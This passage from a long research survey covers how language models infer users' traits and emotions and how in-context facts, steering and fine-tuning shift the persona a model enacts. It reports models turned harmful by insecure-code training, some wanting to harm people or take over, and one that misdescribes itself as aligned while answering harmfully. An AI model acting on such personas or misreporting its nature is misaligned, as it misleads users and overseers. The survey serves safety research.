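The probes may rely mostly on vocabulary. When the researchers shuffled the words of each excerpt, which destroys the syntax, the probes still separated Eliot from Woolf with over 90% accuracy. They also trained a probe to separate *Madame Bovary* from Victor Hugo's *Ninety-Three*, and it was 79% accurate on the original French and 82% accurate on English translations. A good translator tries to preserve the style, but the story survives translation much more reliably, so I read this as some evidence that the probe detects subject matter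 rather than style.

Separating writing style from subject matter properly requires texts by different people about the same thing. The student essays in the 2024 test come close, since the students wrote on set topics. This makes the model's 80% score on gender harder to attribute to some writers discussing their car and others their dancing, though the students still had plenty of room to choose different examples.

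### Tone and emotion

Models can easily tell whether a writer's tone is positive or negative. The network trained on Amazon reviews, described earlier, tracked whether a buyer was pleased without ever seeing a star rating. Working out what someone feels in a particular situation is harder, partly because people often don't show it.

In *Situation Graph Prediction for User Perspective Modeling*, Shin, Alirezaie and colleagues (2026) compared how well models infer a person's emotions with how well they infer plainer facts. They invented a 28-year-old marketing analyst in Toronto and 75 situations in her life. For each situation, they started with a structured description covering who was there, where it happened and what she felt. A language model then wrote emails, chat logs and calendar entries to fit the description, and some situations also had images or audio. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash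 and Claude Sonnet 4 had to reconstruct the description from this material, given three solved examples.

GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude all identified participants and places more readily than emotions. The scores combine precision with recall, the share of the true items that a model found. After an adjustment, the gap in scores between plain facts and emotions was 0.53 for GPT-4o, 0.67 for Gemini and 0.70 for Claude.

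Shin and colleagues scaled each score by how varied its labels were, because the descriptions used only 7 different labels for emotional states and 101 for the plainer facts, which makes a lucky guess about emotion much more likely. Before scaling, the two kinds of score were much closer together. The direction of the result is believable, since it held for models from three companies, but I wouldn't put much weight on its size. The study covers one imaginary person, and the models are no longer current.

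The model's score may also partly reflect how much emotion the documents convey. A curt email could come from someone who is stressed, angry or just busy, and if the rest of the text doesn't show which, even a perfect reader will often be wrong. The researchers expect real messages to be harder still to read, because synthetic ones lack the noise of ordinary life.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions internally. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. This is much the same method as the one used for the dice task vectors. It gives a direction in the activations for each emotion, such as "sad"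 or "proud", and the researchers can measure how strongly any text activates it.

The directions respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. "Feeling sad" and "not feeling sad" produce similar responses in the early layers, but by the late layers the response to "not feeling sad" has dropped almost to zero. In another test, a user says they feel great and all their pain is gone after taking some Tylenol. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" direction more active in the late layers, while the model was still reading the user's message.

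That user hasn't noticed the danger and isn't terrified. The activation reflects the danger of the situation. So a high reading on a user's message doesn't always reflect the mood the model has inferred in the user, and anyone building an emotion detector from these directions would have to allow for that.

The model appears to keep the user's emotions largely separate from the Assistant's, as the shop's help line would need it to. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different mood from the user's, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. Emotion readings at the end of the message were almost unrelated to those just before the reply, with a correlation of 0.11. The reading for the "loving" direction rose before every reply, whatever the user's mood. The readings just before the reply also predicted the reply's emotion better than those at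 the end of the message, with a correlation of 0.87 against 0.59.

So the model can detect one emotion in the user's message and prepare another for its reply. But the 0.11 may not be typical, because the researchers chose messages where the two emotions should differ. In ordinary chats they should often match, such as when a user shares good news.

The model can also keep track of several people's emotions. In 16 short texts, two people felt different emotions, and a later sentence mentioned both people again. For example, when a pronoun such as "her" referred back to a calm friend, the "calm" direction became active again in the later layers, while the direction for the other person's emotion stayed low. The paper also reports that the model represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's.

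The researchers could not find a signal that stays on throughout a conversation and shows how a character feels. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. On similar dialogues, it picked the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases where a character was hiding it and in 39% where the character chatted about a neutral topic. Chance would be about 7%. But on ordinary documents the probe responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

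The researchers' best guess is that the model retrieves a character's emotions from the earlier text when they are relevant. This includes the Assistant, which seems to have no constantly active mood of its own. If this is right, a character's emotional consistency depends on whether the model retrieves the relevant lines from among the many in a long conversation.

All of this assumes that the model correctly identifies who is speaking. Chat software labels each stretch of text with its source, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the source largely by how the text sounds, even when that conflicts with the label.

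### Does a chatbot hold a picture of its user?

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that Llama-2-Chat 13B keeps an estimate of a user's age throughout a conversation about hotels, without being asked to guess it, and that this estimate shapes the model's advice.

No suitable set of real chats with known user traits existed, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, level of education or social class. They added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on) to the end of each conversation and trained probes to predict the trait from the activations at that point. On conversations held back from training, the probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for class.

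The researchers also steered the model, using a second set of probes trained on the end of the user's last message. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions, pushed the model's activations towards contrasting groups of users, and had GPT-4 judge which answer suited which group. GPT-4 matched them correctly every time for age and education, 93% of the time for gender and 97% for class. Some of the changes were unpleasant. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first offered direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's class to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

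Then 19 real people tried a version of the chatbot with the probes' readings on a dashboard. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A dashboard that always displayed "adult woman with a degree" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees, at least 17 were in the 18–64 age band that the probes call "adult", and 11 were women. The model had no information about who had been recruited, so its guesses may still be informative, but the sample is too uniform to show that they are good. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70% for men and 59% for women.

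The high scores on synthetic chats have a different weakness. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's accuracy means nothing until we know what the text alone gives away. Garg calls the score available from simple features of the text the floor, and the best score that anyone could get from the full input the ceiling. The useful figure is the share of the space between them that the probe covers:

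U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.95 covers 90% of the range above a floor of 0.50, but only about 17% of the range above a floor of 0.94. With the higher floor, a small error in estimating it could account for the probe's entire gain.

Garg trained a baseline classifier for the user attributes on n-grams, which are short sequences taken directly from the text, without using the model's activations. It scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on the same conversations, and all the original probe scores fell within its margin of error. The classifier did just as well when given only the user's messages.

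The likely reason is that Chen and colleagues had told GPT-3.5 to make sure each conversation reflected the user's attribute, and it filled the conversations with clues. Garg's result shows that the raw text would have been enough to infer the attribute. Chen and colleagues had been reassured that accuracy rose in the deeper layers, which suggested that the probes weren't just relying on the raw text.

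Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal picture of the user. Other well-known probes did better in the same reanalysis. Some probes for whether a statement is true scored 0.97 on a new kind of statement, where the text-only classifier was at chance. The text-only classifier for user attributes also did worse on unfamiliar text, falling to between 0.76 and 0.90 when Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's. A probe that outperformed the classifier on that test would be stronger evidence of an internal picture.

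This criticism doesn't undermine the steering results, which show that the directions affect what the model writes, but those results don't establish that the directions represent the user. Steering the model towards "cheap travel" might also remove direct flights from the answer. A better test would separate the user from the topic, for instance with a pensioner who wants a present for a teenage grandchild. A model that represents its user should represent an old person asking about a young one. The experiments on emotion show that a much newer model can represent two people separately in roughly this way, but Chen and colleagues did not test this for age or class.

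### Stereotypes as evidence

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, avoided much of the problem with wording by training their probes only on introductions, in which a user either stated something like "I am a 16-year-old" or gave no personal information. They then applied the probes to conversations about food, drink, hobbies and character traits, where the clues, such as a fondness for miso soup, had not appeared in the training data. They tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

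When users didn't state their race, six rounds of stereotyped remarks could greatly change the race that the probes inferred. The probe for Gemma 2 9B labelled the user Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 0% to 24.6%.

A model that updates correctly should give such clues some weight, but not much. Suppose each of six remarks is twice as likely to come from an Asian user as from anyone else. If the remarks were independent, they would multiply the odds that the user is Asian by 2⁶, or 64. But someone who loves miso soup is more likely to love sushi too, whatever their background, so a model that treats the remarks as independent will end up far too certain.

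The probes are somewhat suspect here too. In neutral conversations, those for Gemma and Llama drifted towards labelling the user a child, for no apparent reason. This suggests that the probes become unreliable as a conversation moves away from the introductions they were trained on. But the researchers also checked, without a probe, which group the model gave the highest probability after the words "I think the race of this user is", and stereotyped topics shifted that too.

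The models rarely stated these inferences when asked directly, so asking a chatbot what it has inferred about you is a poor way to find out. In response to questions such as "What is my race?", they named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. The inferences were more apparent in responses to indirect requests. After a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, Llama was asked for a story about a festival from the user's own culture and wrote one with Korean street food and K-pop.

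The most worrying results concern users who had stated their identity, which should outweigh any stereotype about the topics they discuss. All three models retained stated identities to some degree, and Llama's probes stayed above 90% accuracy throughout neutral conversations. But when the topics were stereotypically associated with a different group, Llama's probes assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. For some users, including white and non-binary ones, Gemma's probes favoured the stereotyped group (56–74%) over the stated one (24–39%). Gemma's indirect answers also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

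An identity that a user states at the start of a chat is therefore much like an assigned persona. Neplenbroek and colleagues corrected the problem by steering the models' activations towards the identity the user had given. Each model then rated that group the most probable in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. When the user had given no identity, the researchers steered towards "no information" instead, but this mostly failed, and the models' indirect answers mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before.

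## How much context does it take to change the persona a model enacts?

Six rounds of stereotyped small talk sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. A model's estimate of which character it is playing could be just as easy to change. Researchers test this by adding evidence for a new persona one example at a time and recording when the model's answers change.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula for when this happens:

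log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a target persona against everything else the model might enact. N is the number of examples of the persona in the context, and m is the strength of any activation steering. The other four letters are constants that the researchers fit separately for each model and persona. At log-odds of zero, the target persona has a 50% probability, and above that the model will mostly answer in character.

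### Where the formula comes from

The formula is a log-odds sum like the one for the sarcastic friend and the assistant, and the constant b is its starting value. For a persona that post-training discourages, such as a psychopath, b is well below zero.

The term γN^(1−α) represents the evidence from the examples in the context. Each example in these experiments is a statement followed by a "Yes" or "No" answer to whether the speaker would say it. Bigelow and colleagues assume that every answer that contradicts a hypothesis lowers its log-likelihood by a fixed amount. All the answers in the context fit the target persona, so only the alternative's log-likelihood falls, by the same amount with each example. An ideal reasoner with these likelihoods would treat 20 examples as 20 times as much evidence as one.

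In real models, each additional example has less effect. Earlier studies of very long prompts found that a model's prediction error on the nth example falls towards a floor roughly as A/n^α, where α is between 0 and 1. The formula treats A/n^α as the evidence that the nth example adds. Summing this over the first N examples gives about A·N^(1−α)/(1−α), and γ stands for A/(1−α). This γ is unrelated to the forgetting factor γ in the coin-flip experiments. If α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so doubling it takes four times as many examples.

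The formula therefore includes the observed slowdown but doesn't explain it. Part of the reason may be that examples overlap, so a tenth callous answer adds little to the first nine. Simple forgetting is a less likely explanation, because a model that weighed only the last few examples, as Llama did with coin flips, would soon reach a ceiling, whereas N^(1−α) keeps growing.

The term a·m is the amount that steering adds to the log-odds. To steer the model, the researchers take its average activations for answers that match the persona, subtract its average activations for answers that don't, and add m times the difference to the activations in one layer. If the model represents the persona along a single direction, each unit of steering should add the same amount, a, in any context. Bigelow and colleagues therefore interpret steering as a change to the prior, though a fixed amount of extra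 evidence in every context would produce the same equation.

Behaviour depends on probability, which follows from the log-odds:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Log-odds of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 correspond to probabilities of about 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Equal steps in log-odds change the probability little at either end and a lot in the middle, which gives the S-shaped curve. A model's persona can seem unchanged after the first few examples and then shift over the next few, even though the log-odds were rising all along.

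### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose b = −4, or odds of about 55 to 1 against the target persona, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log-odds are −4 + √N, so the persona changes at N = 16. Steering worth +1 lowers this threshold to 9. Without steering, a stronger prior of b = −6, or about 400 to 1 against, raises it to 36.

| Examples in context | b = −4, no steering | b = −4, steering worth +1 | b = −6, no steering |
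|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 12% | 27% | 2% |
| 9 | 27% | 50% | 5% |
| 16 | 50% | 73% | 12% |
| 25 | 73% | 88% | 27% |
| 36 | 88% | 95% | 50% |

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the switching point in general:

N\* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0.5 the outer exponent is 2, so increasing b by 50% multiplies the number of examples needed by 2.25. An ideal reasoner, with α = 0, would need four examples for the first prior and six for the second. A strong prior therefore protects the default persona more when the model accumulates evidence more slowly. For the same reason, a modest weakening of the prior can remove much of that protection.

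### Testing the formula

Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 statements, each set designed to reveal one trait or belief: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, or the view that life has no meaning. The answer that matched the persona was "Yes" for half the statements in each set and "No" for the other half, so a model couldn't match the persona by repeating one word. They showed the model up to 128 statements with matching answers, then gave it a new statement and measured the probability of the matching answer.

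The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B at 25 context lengths and a range of steering strengths, averaging over 100 random sequences of examples for each combination. This gave 725 averages per model and persona for the formula to fit with four constants. To check the predictions, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the missing values. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For the switching points alone, it was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

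The switching points are a harder test than correlation with the averages, because the personas usually take over well before 128 examples. Many of the averages are therefore close to 100%, and most S-shaped curves would correlate well with them. The researchers also held out some steering strengths but never a whole persona. So the formula fills gaps well in the data for a persona already measured, but these results don't show that it can predict the switching point of a new one.

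The formula also worked for Llama 3.1 70B, which switched after only a few examples, and for a task that required learning scrambled labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. It worked less well (a correlation of 0.87) for traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science.

Steering was less reliable than examples. It worked mainly in one layer of each model, and it had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini. When the researchers steered too strongly, the answers moved back towards 50–50, even after many examples.

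The formula also allows only two hypotheses, the target persona and everything else, so it can't describe a context that favours the sarcastic friend over the hostile stranger while making both more likely than the assistant. And because the researchers fitted it to averages, it doesn't show whether the persona changes gradually or all at once within a single conversation.

### Biographical facts

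A model that has answered 40 questionnaire items like a psychopath may have learned only how to fill in that questionnaire. Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested whether a persona picked up from context spreads to unrelated questions in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (February 2026). Earlier work had found such spread after fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights.

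Researchers wrote question-and-answer pairs about details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace, favourite music and daily habits. Each answer was true and harmless, and no single one identified him. After placing some of these pairs in the context, the researchers asked the model five questions about its identity, such as its name and its mother's name. In separate conversations with the same facts, they asked five open questions on other subjects, including what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers.

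Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler about half the time after six facts and almost always after 15. This rate rose in an S-shaped curve that fitted the formula well. As it rose, the average score of the model's answers to the open questions for alignment with human values fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100, although none of the facts concerned politics or ethics.

Six first-person biographical answers can be enough to change the persona because an AI assistant almost never says things like "I was born in Austria", which makes each answer unusually strong evidence. When the researchers mixed in ordinary assistant answers, such as one saying it has no birthplace, the persona changed later, as the log-odds sum would predict.

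The open questions also made the persona easy to express, because ruling the world is a natural subject for a dictator. On a broader set of 38 questions, which included daily life and science, the score fell only from about 91 to 74. Berczi and colleagues note that the answers to many of these questions, especially those about AI and society, depend fairly little on the persona.

Qwen3-Next 80B needed more facts than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant of the three. GPT-4.1's answers identified it as Hitler up to about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. GPT-4.1 was much easier to turn into the killer robot from the 1984 film *The Terminator*. It gave evil answers 44% of the time after one example, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32 examples. Resistance therefore depends on the combination of model and persona, so a single ranking of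 models would be misleading.

Three datasets, made up of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, had changed a model's persona through fine-tuning but had essentially no effect in context, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a model can switch only to a coherent character that its training data represents well. The likelihood ratio could also explain the result. The default Assistant will readily name a bird or a dish when asked, so such an answer is only weak evidence of a different speaker.

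A later paper by Kim, Berczi and Ududec covers nine personas and thirteen models. The models needed between three and ten facts about a persona to adopt its identity more than half the time. Models that fully adopted a harmless persona gave almost no misaligned answers, while harmful personas led models to express the persona's characteristic views on unrelated questions at rates of up to 80%. The bad behavior therefore depends on who the facts describe and isn't simply the result of a long run of personal questions.

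How well known that person is also matters. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used the same method on Llama 3.3 70B with ten historical figures and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Average adoption was 10% after six facts, 25% after ten and 50% after 32, but the model adopted the more famous characters 80–100% of the time and never adopted some obscure ones.

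So the figure of six facts holds for one very famous man and one model. An average over many characters will also rise more slowly than the curve for any one of them, because the model switches to each character after a different number of facts. For obscure characters, more facts may never be enough, because a model can't name a person it doesn't recognise.

### Answers to nonsense questions

Biographical facts describe a person openly. In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Radmard and colleagues (2025) tested whether seemingly meaningless answers can also contain usable evidence of the persona that gave them.

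The researchers first prompted a model to play a persona that gave either dangerous or safe advice on a single subject, such as medicine, finance or sport. After the model had answered some questions on that subject, they asked it nonsense questions such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" and recorded the log-odds of "Yes" against "No". They then picked the questions that best separated the two personas and paired each with the answer that was more likely under one persona than under the other.

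They then copied these questions and answers into a new conversation without the persona prompt or the advice, and measured the probability the model now gave to safe and dangerous answers it had written earlier. For comparison, they used the same nonsense questions in the same order with random answers. Only the yes/no answers differed, so any difference in the result had to come from them, and each could carry at most one bit of information.

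For Mistral Small 24B, answers from the dangerous persona usually made dangerous advice more likely across subjects. The effect was largest for sports advice, whatever the subject of the original conversation. Llama 3.1 8B was less consistent. Its financial advice hardly changed, and only answers collected after medical advice shifted its advice on every subject.

The result reversed when the researchers left the dangerous advice in the first conversation but removed the prompt that had asked for it, and then collected the yes/no answers. In the new conversation, these answers made Mistral's advice safer. Radmard's untested guess is that the model saw dangerous advice with no explanation for it and adopted a "defensive" persona, which the answers carried into the new conversation. The reversal shows that the same dangerous words can be evidence for different characters, depending on what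 else is in the context.

The researchers magnified the effect on purpose by choosing the most revealing questions from a larger set. They also measured only shifts in probability and did not check whether the model's written advice changed. A few stray yes/no answers in an ordinary chat would presumably have a much smaller effect. But the result suggests that a model can pick up evidence about a persona that a human reader of the same conversation would miss.

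### Inferred identity or role play?

Someone who tried to repeat the Hitler experiment was sceptical, suspecting that the model had recognised an implicit request for role play and was complying with it. After 15 facts, Llama 3.3 70B replied that the user seemed to be assembling a profile of somebody. In another reply, it guessed what a person from that time and place would think about gender roles.

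Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same behaviour, and conceded that persona change from context is "largely role-play". They still count it as a change of persona because many models adopt the figure's typical behaviour as well as the name. They think the difference from fine-tuning may be whether the model is "aware" that it is playing a character.

The sceptical reader had put all the questions and answers into one user message, where first-person answers are weak evidence about who the Assistant is. Kim and colleagues presented the facts as ordinary conversational turns, which should make them much stronger evidence. The format may therefore explain some of the detached replies, though Berczi and colleagues' concession suggests that it can't explain all of them.

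The dispute is between two hypotheses a model could infer from the same facts: that the speaker is Hitler, or that the speaker is the Assistant and the user wants an impression of Hitler. Both predict the same name and the same mother's name, so correct biographical answers can't distinguish them. The formula can't distinguish them either, because it would fit equally well if b were the log-odds that a user wants an impression. The role-play reading is compatible with the Bayesian account, since recognising an unstated request is itself an inference about a latent variable. The two hypotheses differ in what they predict the model will do when the user asks for something the impression doesn't cover.

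*Personascope*, published by Berczi, Kim and colleagues in June 2026, presents a set of tests along these lines. A depth score measures how firmly the model keeps the identity, for instance when a user asks it to step out of character and say which language model it is. A value-drift score measures how much the persona worsens the model's answers to harmful requests and moral questions. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows them for GPT-4.1 as Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books.

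| Source of the persona | Depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 facts in context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with the name only | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt with an instruction to answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

With facts in context, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort but refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. With the full system prompt, it gave advice in Voldemort's voice. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed in response to the facts. Berczi and colleagues classify personas from context as surface role play, which the model drops easily when asked.

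These scores support the concession, but the last row of the table complicates it, because an explicit instruction to play a part produced the deepest persona. A model that obeys an instruction to stay in character will also refuse to step out of it, so a high depth score doesn't prove that the model has stopped performing. A low score is easier to interpret. With only facts in the context, nothing tells the model to stay in character, and GPT-4.1 often dropped the persona. The scores also depend on how the questions are worded. When the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones, the rate at which the Voldemort persona made excuses for knowing modern things fell from 0.94 to 0.55.

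Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether adopting a persona changes what a model internally treats as true. They trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones, then applied it to false claims that a historical figure would have believed, such as the claim, accepted in Darwin's time, that light travels through an invisible ether. If the persona changed what the model treats as true, these claims should move towards the true end of the probe's scale. Prompts and in-context facts moved them little. Even fine-tuning Llama on 300 in-character answers moved them only 5% of the way from false to true.

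The facts did have a small effect. They lowered the probe's scores for most kinds of statement, but less for errors the figure would have believed than for errors the figure would have rejected. On Qwen 3 8B, facts about the right person had this effect on average, but facts about other historical figures and passages from Wikipedia did not.

The researchers also had the models assert one of these errors and then challenged them with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned Llama personas defended the error 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements. They often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character. That could mean the model retained knowledge that the character lacked. It could also be accurate role-play, since a cautious naturalist like Darwin might well defer to expert opinion.

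The probe results are similarly ambiguous. A stable representation of truth shows that the persona hasn't replaced the model's own knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model is answering a request. A model may be able to predict Darwin's words without losing its knowledge of modern physics, just as a novelist can write a convincing Darwin without forgetting it.

The role-play reading is hardest to defend for the nonsense questions, because it is hard to see a request for dangerous advice in answers about teaspoons and magnets. If the effect also appeared in the advice the model writes, compliance with such a request would be a poor explanation for it.

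A more direct experiment would keep the biographical facts fixed and vary the signs that the user wants a performance. The facts could come up incidentally during a long conversation about something else, or the user could say at the start that no role play is wanted. If the model is complying with a request, the persona should weaken sharply in these cases, but if it has inferred who is speaking, the facts should have roughly the same effect.

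Researchers could also train a probe on conversations where a model is openly playing a character, check that it works on new characters, and steer against the direction it finds while leaving the biographical facts in the context. If the model went back to answering as the Assistant, the persona had depended on role-play. If it still gave Hitler's name and views, that would count against the role-play explanation.

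## How firmly does training fix the default Assistant?

Training sets the Assistant's initial probability, which partly determines how many facts or examples it takes to move a model away from that character. The best-known account of this process is the persona selection model, published by Marks and colleagues in February 2026. On this account, post-training selects the Assistant from the many characters a base model can already simulate and fills in its traits. People who use a chatbot are mostly talking to that character.

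Researchers at Anthropic once turned a base model into a passable assistant with a prompt that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. Post-training makes the change permanent and much more detailed. Anthropic's short statement of the *persona selection model* describes the result as "still an enacted human-like persona, just a more tailored one".

### Training examples as evidence about character

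Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give a particular reply to a particular message. Training on that reply should make the Assistant more like that character. As Bayes' rule, this is

p(persona | example) ∝ p(persona) × p(reply | message, persona)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". It is the same calculation as for the curt replies, except that training writes the result into the weights, so it affects every later conversation.

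The best-known evidence is from 2025, when Betley and colleagues trained models to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that they wanted to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the Assistant being a careful programmer and 0.01 to its being a malicious one. The careful programmer would put a security hole in a simple task 1% of the time, and the malicious one 50% of the time. One insecure answer raises the probability of malice to 0.34, and a second raises it to 0.96. But if the user had asked for insecure code, either programmer might supply it 90% of the time, so the answer would leave the probability of malice at 0.01.

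Experiments also support the second half of the example. Training on the same answers did not make the model broadly misaligned when the prompts explicitly requested insecure code. Developers can use this effect deliberately through inoculation prompting, which means rewording training prompts so that an unwanted reply looks like obedience. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for bullying.

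In practice, training moves a model less than the arithmetic implies. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) used GPT-4o to score models' answers to eight open-ended questions for alignment, from 0 to 100. Training on insecure code lowered GPT-4.1's average from 93 to 42 and GPT-4o's from 93 to 68. Training on secure code left both above 93.

A model can learn how the Assistant behaves from descriptions as well as from examples. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no German replies. Tice and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to the text a model learned from before post-training, and the finished assistant's behaviour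 shifted towards the behaviour described.

One critic objected that the persona selection model could have explained the opposite result just as well. Far more programmers are careless than malicious, so if training on insecure code had not produced misbehaviour, its supporters could have said that the language model had correctly inferred a careless programmer. A co-author replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. In about a sixth of them, the assistant makes a file readable, writable and executable by everyone, without being asked. The assistant usually fills in only a few lines of a template, and those lines always contain a vulnerability.

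The reply is convincing about the direction of the effect but doesn't help predict its size. The size depends on how the model divides its probability among malice, carelessness and sarcasm, which nobody has measured in advance. Predicting the results before an experiment would be better evidence than explaining them afterwards.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) comes closer to such a test, because it looks for the converse effect. It started from a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. Safety training on just two subjects, harassment and illegal acts, also made the model safer on kinds of request that had been filtered out of the training data. The model seems to have treated refusing to help with harassment as evidence of a good character, just as insecure code may be evidence of a bad one.

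### Does bad training select a villain?

If fine-tuning on harmful data simply selects a malicious character, that character should act consistently across tasks. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and found consistent behavior for only three of them. After training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice, the model gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 87–93% of test questions. It also said it resembled the misaligned system 96–100% of the time when shown descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system.

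Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice also gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of questions, respectively. But these models chose the description of the aligned system every time. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly for 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its very harmful ones.

The persona selection model can also accommodate these results, because a malicious character might lie about being malicious. But it didn't predict which datasets would produce a character that admits to being malicious and which would produce one that lies about it. Weckauff and colleagues instead think training can change the traits behind harmful behaviour without changing those behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and self-description in the model's activations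 were nearly at right angles.

Costa and Vicente argue that harmful training also damages a model's ability to play characters. They had four models answer a questionnaire about morality as each of 100 personas, ten times per question. For GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the 0–5 scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code. The stability of each persona's repeated answers also fell, by 75% on average across the four models on the paper's measure.

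Training on secure code lowered stability by 60%, so most of the damage came from fine-tuning of any kind. After secure training, the answers that varied mostly moved by one point, while after insecure training they more often moved by two or more. General ability showed no detectable drop on a knowledge test. Costa and Vicente call the change "persona-model collapse", although the average answers of different personas moved further apart.

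These results make it harder to treat training as only reweighting fixed personas. In the mixture formula, harmful training would change both the personas' weights and what each persona says.

### Directions for traits

A model's internal activations can show whether training and context change its character in the same way. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. They start with a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and collect replies that show the trait and replies that don't. The trait's direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations, as in the steering experiments with in-context examples.

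Adding the "evil" vector makes a model's replies more malicious. The same vectors also register a change of character whether it comes from a system prompt, examples in the context or fine-tuning. This supports the idea that a training example and a sentence in a prompt are both evidence about the speaker. Developers can also use the vectors to detect when fine-tuning is shifting a model's character, and can counteract the shift by steering during training.

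In a separate study of GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found an internal feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Such directions may therefore come from the model's existing knowledge of villains, which harmful training seems to reuse.

One direction per trait may be too simple, though. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, trained a probe for a persona, removed the direction it used, and repeated this until a probe could do no better than chance. Together, the removed directions form a subspace for the persona. When a prompt had already given Llama 3 8B an Indian cultural persona, turning down this subspace reduced the persona's presence by 79%, while subtracting the single average-difference direction had almost no effect.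 But the single direction reduced refusals of requests by 22% and the subspace by only 4%, so the number of directions needed apparently varies from one character to another.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the method from single traits to whole characters, to find where the Assistant lies among them. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive mind, they wrote five system prompts and combined each with the same 240 questions, giving 1,200 replies per role. They used another model to discard replies that didn't express the role, then averaged the activations over the rest.

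They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at one end, and reviewers, analysts and consultants were at the other. The default Assistant was very close to the reviewers' end. When each component was scaled so that its two most extreme roles were at 0 and 1, the Assistant was within 0.03 of that end on the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end on each of the next nine.

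For their experiments, they defined the axis more directly:

Assistant Axis = average activation of the default Assistant − average activation of the other roles

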